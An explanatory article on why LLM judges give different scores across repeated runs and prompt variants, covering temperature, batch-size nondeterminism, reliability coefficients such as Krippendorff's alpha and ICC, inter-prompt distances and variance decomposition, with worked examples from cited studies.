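# Run-to-run variability of LLM scores: how the scale, the output format and the order of options change consistency

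## How a language model produces a score, and why a second run can differ

Large language models now do much of the grading that people once did by hand. Social scientists use them to rate the toxicity of comments or the political leaning of news sentences, and companies use them to check their chatbots' answers to customers. A model in this role is called an LLM judge, and the text it scores is an item. The same judge can give the same item a 3 on one request and a 4 on the next, and the score can change again when someone rewrites the scale from five points to ten. People often recommend a coarse scale, arguing that fewer points leave less room for disagreement. Whether this advice is sound depends on what causes the disagreement, and therefore on how the judge produces a score.

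### From the prompt to the recorded number

Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, had five models score texts on sixteen versions of a rating scale. Their prompt for political leaning is typical. It opens with the task of evaluating the overall political leaning of a US news text, then sets the scale, from 1 for "far left" through 3 for "neutral" to 5 for "far right". The instructions that follow are to use only evidence in the text, not to infer a leaning from the topic alone, and to choose the midpoint when the evidence is mixed or unclear. The prompt then asks for a JSON object (structured text that a program can read) containing only the final score, with no explanation, and ends with the text to be scored.

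A language model writes its answer one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a symbol such as a digit. At each step the model computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The software turns the logits into probabilities, picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats. With this prompt the first few tokens hardly matter, because the instructions specify the opening brace and the name of the entry. At the digit's position, the probability may spread over 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. These five probabilities are the score distribution for that item under that prompt. The software draws one digit, the model closes the brace, and a parser extracts the digit and stores it.

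The stored number is thus a single draw, and it leaves out most of what the model computed. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) gives an example in which a judge rates two short stories from 1 to 5. The most probable score is 5 for both, so recording only that score produces a tie, even though the means of the two distributions are 3.84 and 3.31.

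The parser can also add errors. *Same Input, Different Scores* (Lau, 2026) had five commercial models score a company chatbot's answers and found that the models sometimes departed from the required format even when their scores were similar. The parser then failed or recorded a wrong number. In a table of results, these parsing errors look like inconsistent judgement.

### Temperature, and why some items vary more than others

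The step from logits to probabilities is a function known as the softmax, and it has one adjustable setting, the temperature T. If zₖ is the logit of score k, the probability of that score is

p(k) = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over all the scores (strictly, over all tokens, but the others have almost no probability at this point). Suppose that one news sentence sits between neutral and right-leaning, with logits of −2, 1, 4, 3.8 and 1 for the scores 1 to 5. A second sentence is plainly far right, with logits of −4, −2, 0, 3 and 8. The formula then gives the following probabilities, and from them the chance that two separate runs return different scores.

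| Item | T | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Two runs differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split between 3 and 4 | 0.5 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 59.7% | 40.0% | 0.1% | 48% |
| Split between 3 and 4 | 1 | 0.1% | 2.6% | 52.1% | 42.6% | 2.6% | 55% |
| Split between 3 and 4 | 2 | 2.1% | 9.3% | 41.7% | 37.7% | 9.3% | 67% |
| Clear 5 | 0.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% | under 0.1% |
| Clear 5 | 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 99.3% | 1% |
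| Clear 5 | 2 | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.7% | 7.4% | 90.1% | 18% |

A higher temperature flattens the distribution and a lower one sharpens it. At temperature T, the odds of one score against another equal exp(gap / T), where the gap is the difference between their logits. The split item has a gap of 0.2 between its two leading scores, so at a temperature of 1 the odds are only about 1.2 to 1. The clear item has a gap of 5, and its odds are about 148 to 1. A judge can therefore be very consistent on most of a dataset and close to a coin toss on the rest. A moderate cut in temperature does little for the items that vary most. Going from 1 to 0.5 lowers the chance of disagreement on the split item only from 55% to 48%.

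### What a written explanation adds

Many scoring prompts require the model to write a short explanation before the score. The score then depends on both the prompt and that explanation. Sampling at a temperature above zero can produce a different explanation on each run, and each explanation leads to its own probability distribution over the possible scores.

Suppose the split sentence praises a tax cut and mocks the politician who proposed it. In half of the runs, the explanation focuses on the tax cut, and the model then gives a score of 4 with 90% probability and 3 with 10%. In the other half, it focuses on the mockery, and the probabilities are reversed. The variance of the score after either explanation is only 0.09. Over many runs, 3 and 4 come up equally often, so the total variance is 0.25. The remaining 0.16 is the variance between the mean scores for the two explanations, 3.9 and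 3.1. In general, the total variance of a score is the average variance among scores that follow the same explanation plus the variance between the mean scores for different explanations.

Wang and colleagues measured how much the score distribution narrows when the model writes an explanation first. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, score answers from 1 to 9, then rescaled the scores so that the full range has length 1. On RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with known preferences, the average standard deviation of the distribution was 0.103 without an explanation and 0.039 with one. For the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 0.101 and 0.060. They attributed the narrowing to the model's commitment to one line of reasoning. But they generated each explanation by always taking the most probable token, so their figures leave out variation between explanations, and a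 narrow distribution at the final digit is weak evidence that the judge would return the same score on a fresh run.

Asking for a bare number does not always avoid this, because many current models generate reasoning before the visible answer. Reasoning is always on in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and a request to disable it returns an error. Jo and colleagues used a prompt that forbids explanations, but they still ran every model with reasoning enabled at the lowest level.

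### Why temperature zero does not settle the matter

At a temperature of zero, the software skips the draw and takes the token with the largest logit, which is called greedy decoding. With identical logits, the split item would get a 3 on every run. But when Lau ran each question ten times at temperature 0, most of the models still gave varying scores, and Anthropic warns in the reference for its software library that results at 0.0 "will not be fully deterministic". Fixing the random number generator's seed does not remove this variation either. As *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out, the seed controls the sampling, but the remaining variation comes from the arithmetic and the system that serves the model.

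Computers store logits, and all the numbers used to compute them, with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in bfloat16, a 16-bit format commonly used to run language models, in which the next number above 1 is about 1.0078. If 0.0016 and 0.0027 are added first, their total of 0.0043 is just large enough that adding it to 1 rounds up to 1.0078. If 0.0016 is added to 1 first, the result rounds back down to 1, and the same happens when 0.0027 is added. In the 32-bit format, both orders give the same result.

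Yuan and colleagues attributed the change in order between two identical requests to the many parallel threads of a graphics processor, which may finish in a different order each time. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, quotes that explanation and rejects it as incomplete. The same matrix multiplication on the same data, repeated a thousand times on a graphics processor, gave identical bits each time. The computation that takes a language model from prompt to logits usually contains no step whose result depends on which thread finishes first.

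The order of the additions changes because of other people's requests. A server processes requests that arrive together as a batch, so the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. Kernels, the low-level routines that do the arithmetic, use different methods for different batch sizes. With a large batch, there is enough work for each processor core to add up a whole row of numbers. With a small batch, this would leave some cores idle, so the kernel may split each row among several cores and then combine the partial sums, which changes the order of the additions and how they round. The same batch would always give the same result, but a user sees and controls only one request in it.

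Thinking Machines Lab asked the model Qwen3-235B a thousand times, at temperature 0, to describe the physicist Richard Feynman, and got 80 different answers. All thousand were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token they split, with 992 placing Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". The lab then rewrote the kernels to add in the same order whatever the batch size, a property it calls batch invariance. All thousand answers then came out identical, which is strong evidence that the order of addition had caused the differences. The new kernels are slower. On a smaller model, a test load that had taken 26 seconds took 55 with the first version and 42 with an improved one.

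Such tiny differences can change a judge's score only where two tokens are almost tied. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compared the top token at 32,640 positions when a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, processed a text alone and in a batch of 32. In float16, a more precise 16-bit format than bfloat16, the top token changed at 62 positions. All 62 were among the 1,405 where the two leading logits lay within 0.05 of each other, and repeating the test without a batch produced no changes. In bfloat16 the disturbances were eight times as large, and the top token changed at 320 positions. By these figures, the split item above, with its gap of 0.2, would keep its top token in float16 but could lose it in bfloat16, while the clear 5 would stay the same in both. Larger models will have other thresholds, but the split items are again the ones that vary,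 as they are with sampling.

A quick check for repeatability can miss differences caused by batching, because they appear only at some text lengths and batch sizes. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batching disturbed more than half of the positions in texts of 384 tokens at batch sizes of 8 and 16, and none in texts of 512 tokens. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a test of one prompt on Qwen3-8B in which a batch of 8 changed the answer from the 58th token on, while batches of 32 and 128 did not change it.

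A judge's score is more likely to vary between runs if the judge explains itself first, because a long explanation contains many near-ties between possible next tokens, and a single early change can alter the rest of the text. Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding on twelve combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. In bfloat16, the accuracy of a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the twelve combinations. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which does not produce long reasoning, the standard deviation was 1.71 points. With 32-bit arithmetic, the variation nearly disappeared for both models. The figures do not carry over directly to judges, because the models were solving problems with right answers rather than assigning scores, but the mechanism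 should.

The provider can also change the model itself. Cohere's documentation page *predictable outputs* states that the same seed will produce the same tokens, but that updates to the model may invalidate the seed. Unlike the other causes, an update can push all later scores in one direction, as a change of prompt can.

On several current models, users cannot follow the old advice to set the temperature to zero, so some sampling randomness may remain whatever they do. Jo and colleagues note in an appendix that Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite ignores the temperature setting and that OpenAI tells users to leave it out when reasoning is on. Google has since extended the restriction to all its future models, which will return an error if a request includes a temperature. Anthropic tells users of Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2 to omit it.

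### Random spread and systematic shift

All of these differences, except those caused by model updates, arise between runs. A run is one complete request with the prompt, the item and the model unchanged, and run-to-run variability is the spread of scores across such runs. Editing the prompt, for example by listing the five levels from 5 to 1, instead creates a prompt variant. A prompt variant can change the logits, which shifts the whole score distribution before the software draws a score.

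The split item shows how easily random variation can be confused with the effect of a prompt change. Suppose reversing the list raises the logit of 4 from 3.8 to 4.1 and leaves the other logits unchanged. At a temperature of 1, the mean score rises from 3.45 to 3.52, while single runs scatter around the mean with a standard deviation of 0.6. Establishing this shift of 0.07 on this item alone would take several hundred runs of each variant. At temperature zero, the same change turns a 3 into a 4 on every run, barring a numerical near-tie, so the judge looks perfectly consistent across runs even though its scores differ by a full point between prompts. Averaging repeated runs shrinks the random spread in proportion to the square root of the number of runs, but it does not remove the shift.

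Real data contain both systematic shifts and run-to-run variability. Jo and colleagues had models rate the toxicity of 5,000 online comments on scales that allow decimals. On scales centred on zero, 47 to 52% of the comments landed in the top third, against 12 to 22% on scales without negative numbers. Chance would not move that many comments in the same direction, so this shift is systematic. They also found that changing one feature of the scale moves a score by about 0.10 of the scale's length, but this result is harder to interpret. It averages the absolute difference between two scores for each text, so a text whose score varies between runs would add to the average even if both requests used the same prompt. Since the models ran at default or recommended sampling settings, some of the 0.10 may be run-to-run variability. Separating that variability from the effect of the scale requires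 repeated runs of each prompt.

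## How the variation is measured

Repeated runs produce a table of scores, with a row for each item and a column for each run. Researchers can reduce this table to one number in several ways. Two sets of scores with the same flip rate can have reliability coefficients of 0.96 and 0, so a claim that one scale is more consistent than another means little without the name of the measure.

### Differences in score points

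The plainest measure is the standard deviation across runs. If xᵢᵣ is the score of item i on run r, R is the number of runs and x̄ᵢ is the item's mean score, then

sᵢ = √( Σᵣ (xᵢᵣ − x̄ᵢ)² / (R − 1) )

and the average of sᵢ over all items gives one figure for the judge. That average hides how unevenly the variation falls. If ten items in a hundred have a standard deviation of 0.7 and the rest never vary, the average is 0.07, which describes no item in the set. With few runs, sᵢ also tends to come out too low. Averaging the variances and taking the square root at the end largely removes this bias, but it gives more weight to the unstable items (0.22 in the same example).

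The flip rate is the share of items whose score differs between two runs or two prompt variants. The mean absolute difference also takes account of how far each score moved. For n items scored under A and B, where A and B are either two runs or two variants,

flip rate = (number of items with xᵢᴬ ≠ xᵢᴮ) / n

mean absolute difference = Σᵢ |xᵢᴬ − xᵢᴮ| / n

A move from 4 to 3 and a move from 5 to 1 count equally in the flip rate. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) reports both the flip rate and the mean absolute difference for five judges, and sometimes one is higher where the other is lower. Adding a sample answer marked as worth 5 points to the prompt changed 37.6% of Qwen3-32B's scores on one dataset and 44.6% on another, but the mean absolute difference was 0.77 on the first and only 0.65 on the second. Dividing the mean absolute difference by the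 flip rate shows that the scores that changed moved by an average of 2.0 points on the first dataset and 1.5 on the second.

The flip rate also misses shifts in probability that do not change the answer. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model whose probability of answering "yes" falls from 95% to 85%. Its most probable answer is still "yes", so a flip rate based on that answer stays at zero.

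Flip rates also depend on the number of runs. If a judge gives an item a 4 with probability 80% and a 3 otherwise, two runs will differ 32% of the time. If a researcher instead runs the same judge five times and counts the item as unstable unless all five scores match, the item will be counted as unstable 67% of the time.

### Scores from scales of different lengths

To compare a five-point scale with a ten-point one, a researcher first has to normalise the scores. With L as the lowest level and H as the highest, the normalised score is

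u = (x − L) / (H − L)

Standard deviations and mean absolute differences can be calculated for u just as for x. The flip rate does not work for comparing a five-point scale with a ten-point one, because their normalised scores coincide only at 0 and 1, so almost every item would count as a flip. Jo and colleagues counted category changes instead and found that changing the scale put roughly 20% of texts in a different category. The average shift in u was 0.10, which equals 0.4 of a point on a scale from 1 to 5 and 0.9 of a point on a scale from 1 to 10. Category counts depend on where the boundaries lie. If the categories are thirds of the scale, a text that moves from 0.32 to 0.35 changes category, but one that moves from 0.36 to 0.64 does not.

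Normalising also introduces differences between scales. A neutral text gets a 3 on the five-point scale, or 0.5 after normalising. The ten-point scale has no midpoint, so the same text must get a 5 or a 6, which normalise to 0.44 and 0.56. One step equals 0.25 after normalising on the five-point scale and 0.11 on the ten-point scale, so rounding to fewer levels can lower the flip rate while making each flip larger.

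### Coefficients that compare noise with the differences among items

Whether a spread of 0.2 points matters depends on how far apart the items are. Reliability coefficients put the two in one ratio. Krippendorff's alpha, which comes from research with human coders, is

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

For scores treated as numbers, the observed disagreement Dₒ is the average squared difference between two scores of the same item. The expected disagreement Dₑ is the average squared difference between any two scores in the data, regardless of item. Alpha is 1 when the runs agree perfectly and about 0 when two scores of one item are no closer than two scores picked at random.

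The intraclass correlation, or ICC, makes a similar comparison with variances:

ICC = σ²(items) / (σ²(items) + σ²(runs))

Suppose a judge scores five items twice. In a varied set, the pairs of scores are 1 and 1, 2 and 2, 3 and 4, 4 and 4, and 5 and 5. In a uniform set, four items score 4 both times, and the fifth scores 3 and then 4. In both sets, only one item's score changes, by one point.

| Measure | Varied set | Uniform set |
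|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 20% | 20% |
| Mean absolute difference | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Average standard deviation | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, scores as numbers | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, scores as unordered labels | 0.77 | 0.00 |
| Intraclass correlation | 0.96 | 0.00 |

The coefficients fall to zero in the uniform set because the items hardly differ, so the one-point change is as large as any difference between them. This drop is useful for someone ranking the items, but it misleads anyone who wants to know how much the judge's scores vary between runs. A judge tested on very good and very bad essays will look more reliable than the same judge tested on average ones.

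*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows how strong this effect can be. Zhu studied a related coefficient, KR-20, which measures how consistently the yes-or-no entries of a checklist rank a set of answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 180 short answers against ten-entry checklists and made errors on 4.72% of the entries. KR-20 was 0.5223 for its verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones. In a simulation that held the error rate at 4.72%, changing only the spread of quality among the answers moved the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68. Zhu recommends reporting the spread of the items beside any such coefficient.

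The table also shows that alpha depends on how it treats the distance between scores. If scores are treated as unordered labels, every disagreement has size 1, and the varied set gets 0.77 instead of 0.96. *Reliability*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, explains that treating the scores as numbers gives credit for near misses but assumes that all steps on the scale are equally large. The intraclass correlation (ICC) also has several forms. If one prompt scores every item exactly a point lower than another, a form that measures only consistency of ranking returns 1, while a form that measures absolute agreement counts the shift as error. When two papers both report "the ICC" between prompts, the values may therefore measure different things.

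### The Prompt Stability Score

In *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2025) used Krippendorff's alpha to measure consistency across repeated runs of one prompt and across different wordings of it. For the within-prompt score, a model labels the same texts (up to 500) thirty times with one prompt, and alpha is calculated as if each run were a human coder. For the between-prompt score, a second model paraphrases the prompt, and alpha measures agreement between the labels from the different wordings. Barrie and colleagues raised the paraphrasing model's temperature from 0.1 to 5.0 in 25 steps, with ten rewritings at each step, so that the wordings moved further from the original, and looked for the point at which agreement broke down.

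With GPT-3.5, most of the twelve tasks had within-prompt scores above 0.8, a common rule of thumb for good agreement. Between-prompt scores generally fell as the paraphrases moved further from the original prompt, and on some tasks they fell quickly even while the wording was still close to it.

The between-prompt score measures the effect of wording together with run-to-run variability, which also lowers the score because each label under each paraphrase comes from a run. Only a comparison with the within-prompt score indicates how much run-to-run variability lowers it. Both scores also depend on the spread of the items, because alpha does. The instruction about output format was deliberately kept the same in every paraphrase, so a high score is no evidence that a prompt would remain consistent with a different scale or different labels.

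The abbreviation PSS can cause confusion. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) uses it for the average absolute difference in performance over all pairs of prompt variants, a measure that Zhuo and colleagues introduced in 2024. A high value of this measure means an unstable prompt.

### The distance between two prompts

Inter-prompt distance is how far the scores under one prompt variant lie from those under another. Suppose a judge scores one item five times with each of two prompts. The scores are 4, 4, 3, 4, 4 with prompt A and 3, 4, 3, 3, 3 with prompt B. The standard deviation is 0.45 under both, so the prompts are equally consistent. Three definitions of inter-prompt distance are in use, and none is standard.

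The gap between mean scores is |x̄ᴬ − x̄ᴮ|. The means are 3.8 and 3.2, so the gap is 0.6.

The Wasserstein distance is the least total movement that would turn one score distribution into the other, counting both the share of scores moved and how far they move. On a scale from 1 to K it equals

W = Σₖ |Fᴬ(k) − Fᴮ(k)|, for k from 1 to K − 1

where F(k) is the share of scores at or below k. Prompt A has 20% of its scores at or below 3 and prompt B has 80%. At every other level the shares are equal, so W is 0.6. Put differently, 60% of A's scores would have to move down one point.

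The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with their average. If P and Q are the two distributions and M = (P + Q) / 2, then

JSD = ½ Σₖ P(k) log₂( P(k) / M(k) ) + ½ Σₖ Q(k) log₂( Q(k) / M(k) )

Here the probability of a score of 3 is 0.2 in P and the probability of a 4 is 0.8. These are reversed in Q, and both are 0.5 in M. Both sums come to 0.28, so the divergence is 0.28 bits. It can range from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no score in common.

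The definitions agree that A and B differ, but other cases pull them apart.

| Prompts compared | Gap between means | Wasserstein | Jensen–Shannon (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B above | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.28 |
| Always 3; always 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always 1; always 5 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Always 3; 2 and 4 equally often | 0 | 1 | 1 |

*The Unsampled Truth* (Schwager, Hau and colleagues, 2026) uses the Wasserstein distance to compare answer distributions, because two other measures miss relevant changes. The difference between means misses a change in spread if the mean stays the same, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence ignores the order of the levels, so a move from 1 to 5 counts no more than a move from 3 to 4. The study had 13 small open-weight models answer personality questionnaires in character on a five-point scale, using many prompts with the same meaning. For the best-known questionnaire,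 the average distance between the answer distributions for two such prompts ranged from 0.50 to 1.05 points, depending on the model. None of this distance came from sampling, because the study read the answer probabilities directly from the models.

When the prompts use different scales, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is close to useless. Normalised five-point and ten-point scores share only their endpoints, so the divergence is near its maximum even if the judge's assessment has not changed. Very fine scales cause a similar problem. Five runs that give 71, 73, 74, 76 and 78 and five that give 70, 72, 75, 77 and 79 have the maximum divergence of 1 bit, although their means differ by only 0.2 on a hundred-point scale. The gap between means and the Wasserstein distance, both calculated on normalised scores, avoid this problem.

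When there are many items, the score differences between two prompts can be averaged as signed or absolute values. If half the items rise by 0.5 under prompt B and half fall by 0.5, the signed average is 0 and the absolute average is 0.5. The absolute average is better at catching such shifts, but it also counts chance differences that would cancel in the signed average.

### How much distance run noise produces

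The distance between two finite batches of scores is unlikely to be exactly zero, even if both come from the same prompt. Suppose prompt A gives a 4 with probability 80% and a 3 otherwise. The means of two separate batches of five runs will then differ by 0.19 on average, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the batches will average 0.09 bits. With fifty runs in each batch, the average gap between means falls to about 0.06. An inter-prompt distance therefore needs a baseline, which is the distance between two batches from the same prompt, with the same items, settings and number of runs. The batches should also come from the same period, since an update to the model between them would look like an effect of the prompt.

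The gap of 0.6 between A and B is three times the average that noise would produce, but a permutation test shows that it is weak evidence of a difference between the prompts. The ten scores contain five 3s and five 4s. If the prompts made no difference, every division of the scores into two groups of five would be equally likely, and 52 of the 252 possible divisions (21%) give a gap of at least 0.6 in either direction. Five runs per prompt on one item are therefore too few to show that the prompts differ. If fifty items all showed the same shift, the average gap would be about fifteen standard errors from zero.

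Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, developed a version of this test for free text. They sample several answers to an original prompt and to a changed one, measure how similar the original prompt's answers are to each other and to the changed prompt's answers, and reshuffle the pooled answers to see how large a difference chance would produce. They argue against the usual shortcut of asking once, changing the prompt and asking again, because it compares two single draws.

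For scores, the size of the error in that shortcut is easy to calculate. If μ is the true mean under a prompt and σ² the variance across runs, the expected squared difference between one run of A and one run of B is

(μᴬ − μᴮ)² + σ²ᴬ + σ²ᴮ

If the observed frequencies in the example are the true probabilities, this is 0.36 + 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.68, and nearly half of it is run-to-run variability. The flip rate between the prompts would also be 68%, but two runs of the same prompt would differ 32% of the time. Subtracting this noise requires repeated runs, because s² can't be calculated from one run per prompt. The squared gap between the means, minus s²/R for each prompt, is an unbiased estimate of the squared shift. Here it is 0.36 − 0.04 − 0.04 = 0.28, or a shift of about 0.53 points.

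Scores can still vary between runs at temperature 0, so using that setting does not solve the problem with a single-run design. Li and colleagues compared a single temperature-0 score under each variant with a single temperature-0 score under the original prompt. Their flip rates therefore include any run-to-run variability in their judges' scores, and the design cannot show how much.

How much a model's answers vary between repeated samples can determine whether a change to the text has a statistically significant effect. Yang and colleagues drew ten answers to each of 100 medical cases from two sizes of Llama 3.1, before and after changing the text. On one question, swapping the patient's gender changed both models' answers by almost the same amount, a divergence of about 0.02 bits. This change was significant only for the larger model, because its answers varied less than half as much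 between repeated samples as the smaller model's.

They also argue for a stricter comparison, because a change to the prompt can have an effect larger than run noise but no larger than that of a trivial rewording. On another set of medical questions, swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9% of DeepSeek-R1's answers, and paraphrasing one sentence changed 14.1%. This suggests using two baselines for rating scales. Rerunning the same prompt shows whether a new scale changes the scores at all, and rewording the prompt without changing the scale shows whether the scale matters more than wording in general.

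A simpler approach is to divide the standard deviation across prompt wordings by the standard deviation across repeated runs of one wording. *ReJump* (2025), which uses a language model to map the steps in other models' reasoning, does this with three wordings and three runs. A ratio near 1 means that changing the wording adds little to the variation between runs. With only three values in each group, the ratio varies widely by chance. Even if the wording had no effect and the noise were normally distributed, the ratio would exceed 2 one time in five.

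Stability between runs also does not reliably predict stability between prompts. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) measured both for language models carrying out tasks. Repeating an unchanged test moved the results by 0.28 to 1.1 percentage points, depending on the model, and changing the prompt moved them more. Of two models that the company Groq serves, the one whose results varied more between reruns varied less when the prompt changed.

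### Splitting the variance into parts

A study with several prompts, several runs of each and many items can estimate all the sources of variation together. The method is generalizability theory, which researchers in educational testing developed to separate the effects of pupils, examiners and tasks. For a single model, it treats the score of item i under prompt p on run r as a sum:

xᵢₚᵣ = μ + aᵢ + bₚ + cᵢₚ + eᵢₚᵣ

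Here μ is the overall mean and aᵢ is how far the item lies above or below it. The term bₚ is the prompt's general leniency or severity, and cᵢₚ is the extra amount by which this prompt favours this item in particular. The remainder, eᵢₚᵣ, is what changes from run to run. If the terms are independent, their variances add up:

σ²(total) = σ²(item) + σ²(prompt) + σ²(item × prompt) + σ²(run, residual)

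When every run is a separate request, the run effect and the unexplained residual are the same term. They can be estimated separately only if runs of different items have something in common, for example if every item was run once on Monday and once on Friday, and the provider updated the model in between.

The variance among runs of the same item and prompt estimates σ²(run, residual). Averaging those runs gives one mean for each combination of item and prompt. Once each item's average and each prompt's average are subtracted, the remaining variance among these means estimates σ²(item × prompt) plus the run variance divided by the number of runs. The variances of the item averages and the prompt averages yield the other two parts in the same way. With one run per combination, the run variance cannot be estimated (Anand, 2026, *Ask Which, Not How Good*), so the interaction cannot be separated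 from run noise.

Anand's study also shows how repeated runs can fail without anyone noticing. The study planned three runs of each judgement, but the service that passed requests to the models had stored earlier answers, and at first 99.8% of the repeated requests returned an identical copy. The measured variance between runs was therefore zero. Anand found the fault because each response carried an identifying number.

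*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) works through an example that includes models as a further source of variation. Kishore simulated the data and chose the variances, so the example illustrates the method and is not evidence about real judges. Three models score 120 short texts by language learners from 0 to 5, using four prompt wordings and five runs of each, which makes 7,200 scores.

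| Source of variation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 1.089 | 67.5% |
| Prompts | 0.053 | 3.3% |
| Models | 0.077 | 4.8% |
| Item × prompt | 0.052 | 3.2% |
| Item × model | 0.154 | 9.5% |
| Prompt × model | 0.009 | 0.5% |
| Item × prompt × model | 0.072 | 4.5% |
| Runs and residual | 0.108 | 6.7% |

For each combination of prompt and model, Krippendorff's alpha across the five runs lies between 0.91 and 0.94, which most researchers would call excellent. But a prompt that favours a particular item favours it on every run, so alpha counts this preference as a real difference between items. With one prompt and one model, the coefficient is in effect

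(1.089 + 0.052 + 0.154 + 0.072) / (1.089 + 0.052 + 0.154 + 0.072 + 0.108) = 0.93

For a researcher who would have accepted any of the prompts and any of the models, only the 1.089 belongs in the numerator, and the coefficient for the same single run is 0.74. If the exact level of the scores matters as well as their order, the denominator also includes the variances for prompts, models and prompt × model, and the coefficient drops to 0.67. The variance components can also help a researcher decide how to divide a budget between prompts and runs.

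Estimates of this kind are imprecise when they are based on few prompt wordings. With four wordings, the 95% interval for Kishore's prompt variance runs from 0.016 to 0.996. The wordings must also specify the same judgement, since adding a criterion changes what is measured.

The purpose of a study determines which differences in scores count as real. Anand used judges to compare 42 chatbot configurations, so the target was differences among the systems, and any variation from the test questions was a nuisance. On two common benchmarks, the systems accounted for only 4.1 to 4.5% of the variance in scores.

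Unlike generalizability theory, the graded response model from educational testing does not assume that scores are equally spaced. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) uses this model to estimate one underlying quality for each item, shared by all prompts, and a separate set of thresholds for each prompt, between 1 and 2, 2 and 3, and so on. If a prompt makes a judge less likely to award a 5, that prompt gets a higher top threshold and the estimated quality of the items stays the same. The paper treats a reliability below 0.7 on this model as a sign that a judge is unfit for the work. Zhu objects that this figure also depends on the spread of the items.

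### Consistency is not accuracy

A judge that answers 4 to everything has a standard deviation of zero, a flip rate of zero and no distance between its scores under any two prompts. Krippendorff's alpha and the intraclass correlation are undefined in this case, because with no differences among the scores both come to zero divided by zero. Schwager and colleagues found a similar case in practice, where some changes to the prompt barely affected the answers of a very small model, Llama-3.2-1B. They attributed this to the model's failure to process that part of the prompt.

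Settings that suppress variation can also make models look more reliable than they are. In *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024) had three small models choose the best of five answers, repeating each judgement 100 times. McDonald's omega, a reliability coefficient, ranged from 0.42 to 0.80 at a temperature of 0.25, but was exactly 1 at a temperature of 0 for every model and every set of questions. The lower temperature made each model repeat one choice from a distribution that also produced others at slightly higher temperatures, without making the model a better judge.

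A judge can also tell items apart reliably for the wrong reasons. Kishore gave the simulated models a preference for longer texts, which added 0.23 points for about every 9.5 extra words, and gave the simulated human raters no such preference. Averaged over all prompts and models, the scores had a reliability of 0.93 and a correlation of 0.88 with the human ratings. The bias raised the reliability because the extra points for length made the items look more different. It became visible only when Kishore compared the gap between model and human scores with the length of the texts.

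For a single item whose correct score is t, the average squared error of a judge splits into two parts:

average (x − t)² = (μ − t)² + σ²

Measures of run-to-run variability reflect only σ². Inter-prompt distance shows that μ has moved, but not whether it has moved towards or away from t. If trained raters agree that the item in the example deserves a 3, prompt A has an average squared error of 0.80 and prompt B has one of 0.20. If they agree on a 4, the figures are reversed. Both prompts have a standard deviation of 0.45 in either case, so the raters' score is needed to choose between them.

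## How much scores vary when nothing in the prompt changes

When researchers gave an LLM judge the same prompt and items several times, the results ranged from no change in five runs to 85% of items getting at least one different score in three runs. Agreement between runs, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, ranged from 0.16 to 0.98. These differences come partly from the task, criterion, model and temperature, and partly from the choice of measure.

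### How the task affects consistency

In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran each of three open-weight judges three times on three tasks, at a temperature of 0.6. In SummaC, the judge reads an article and a summary and outputs 0 if the summary is factually consistent with the article and 1 if not. In SummEval, it scores summaries from 1 to 5 on four criteria. In MT-Bench, it reads two chatbots' answers to the same pair of questions and picks the better chatbot or declares a tie. The table shows alpha across the three runs for the two tasks that ask for a single verdict.

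| Judge | SummaC (two labels) | MT-Bench (three labels) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.326 | 0.265 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.628 | 0.507 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.788 | 0.563 |

Alpha depends on how much the items differ, so these columns alone do not prove that the judges changed their verdicts more often on MT-Bench. Flip rates can show whether Qwen3 did. With two labels, the expected disagreement Dₑ is at most 50%, which it reaches when the judge uses both labels equally often. The observed disagreement is (1 − α) × Dₑ, so two runs of Qwen3 differed on at most 11% of SummaC summaries. The same calculation gives at most 19% for the DeepSeek model and 34% for Llama.

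On MT-Bench, Qwen3 gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of the examples. In the other 38.7%, either one run differed from the other two, so two of the three pairs of runs disagreed, or all three runs differed, so every pair disagreed. The flip rate between two runs is therefore between 26% and 39%, more than twice the highest possible rate on SummaC. The third label gives the judge one more way to change its verdict, but people also find the choice hard, and alpha between the human judges of the same conversations was only 0.478.

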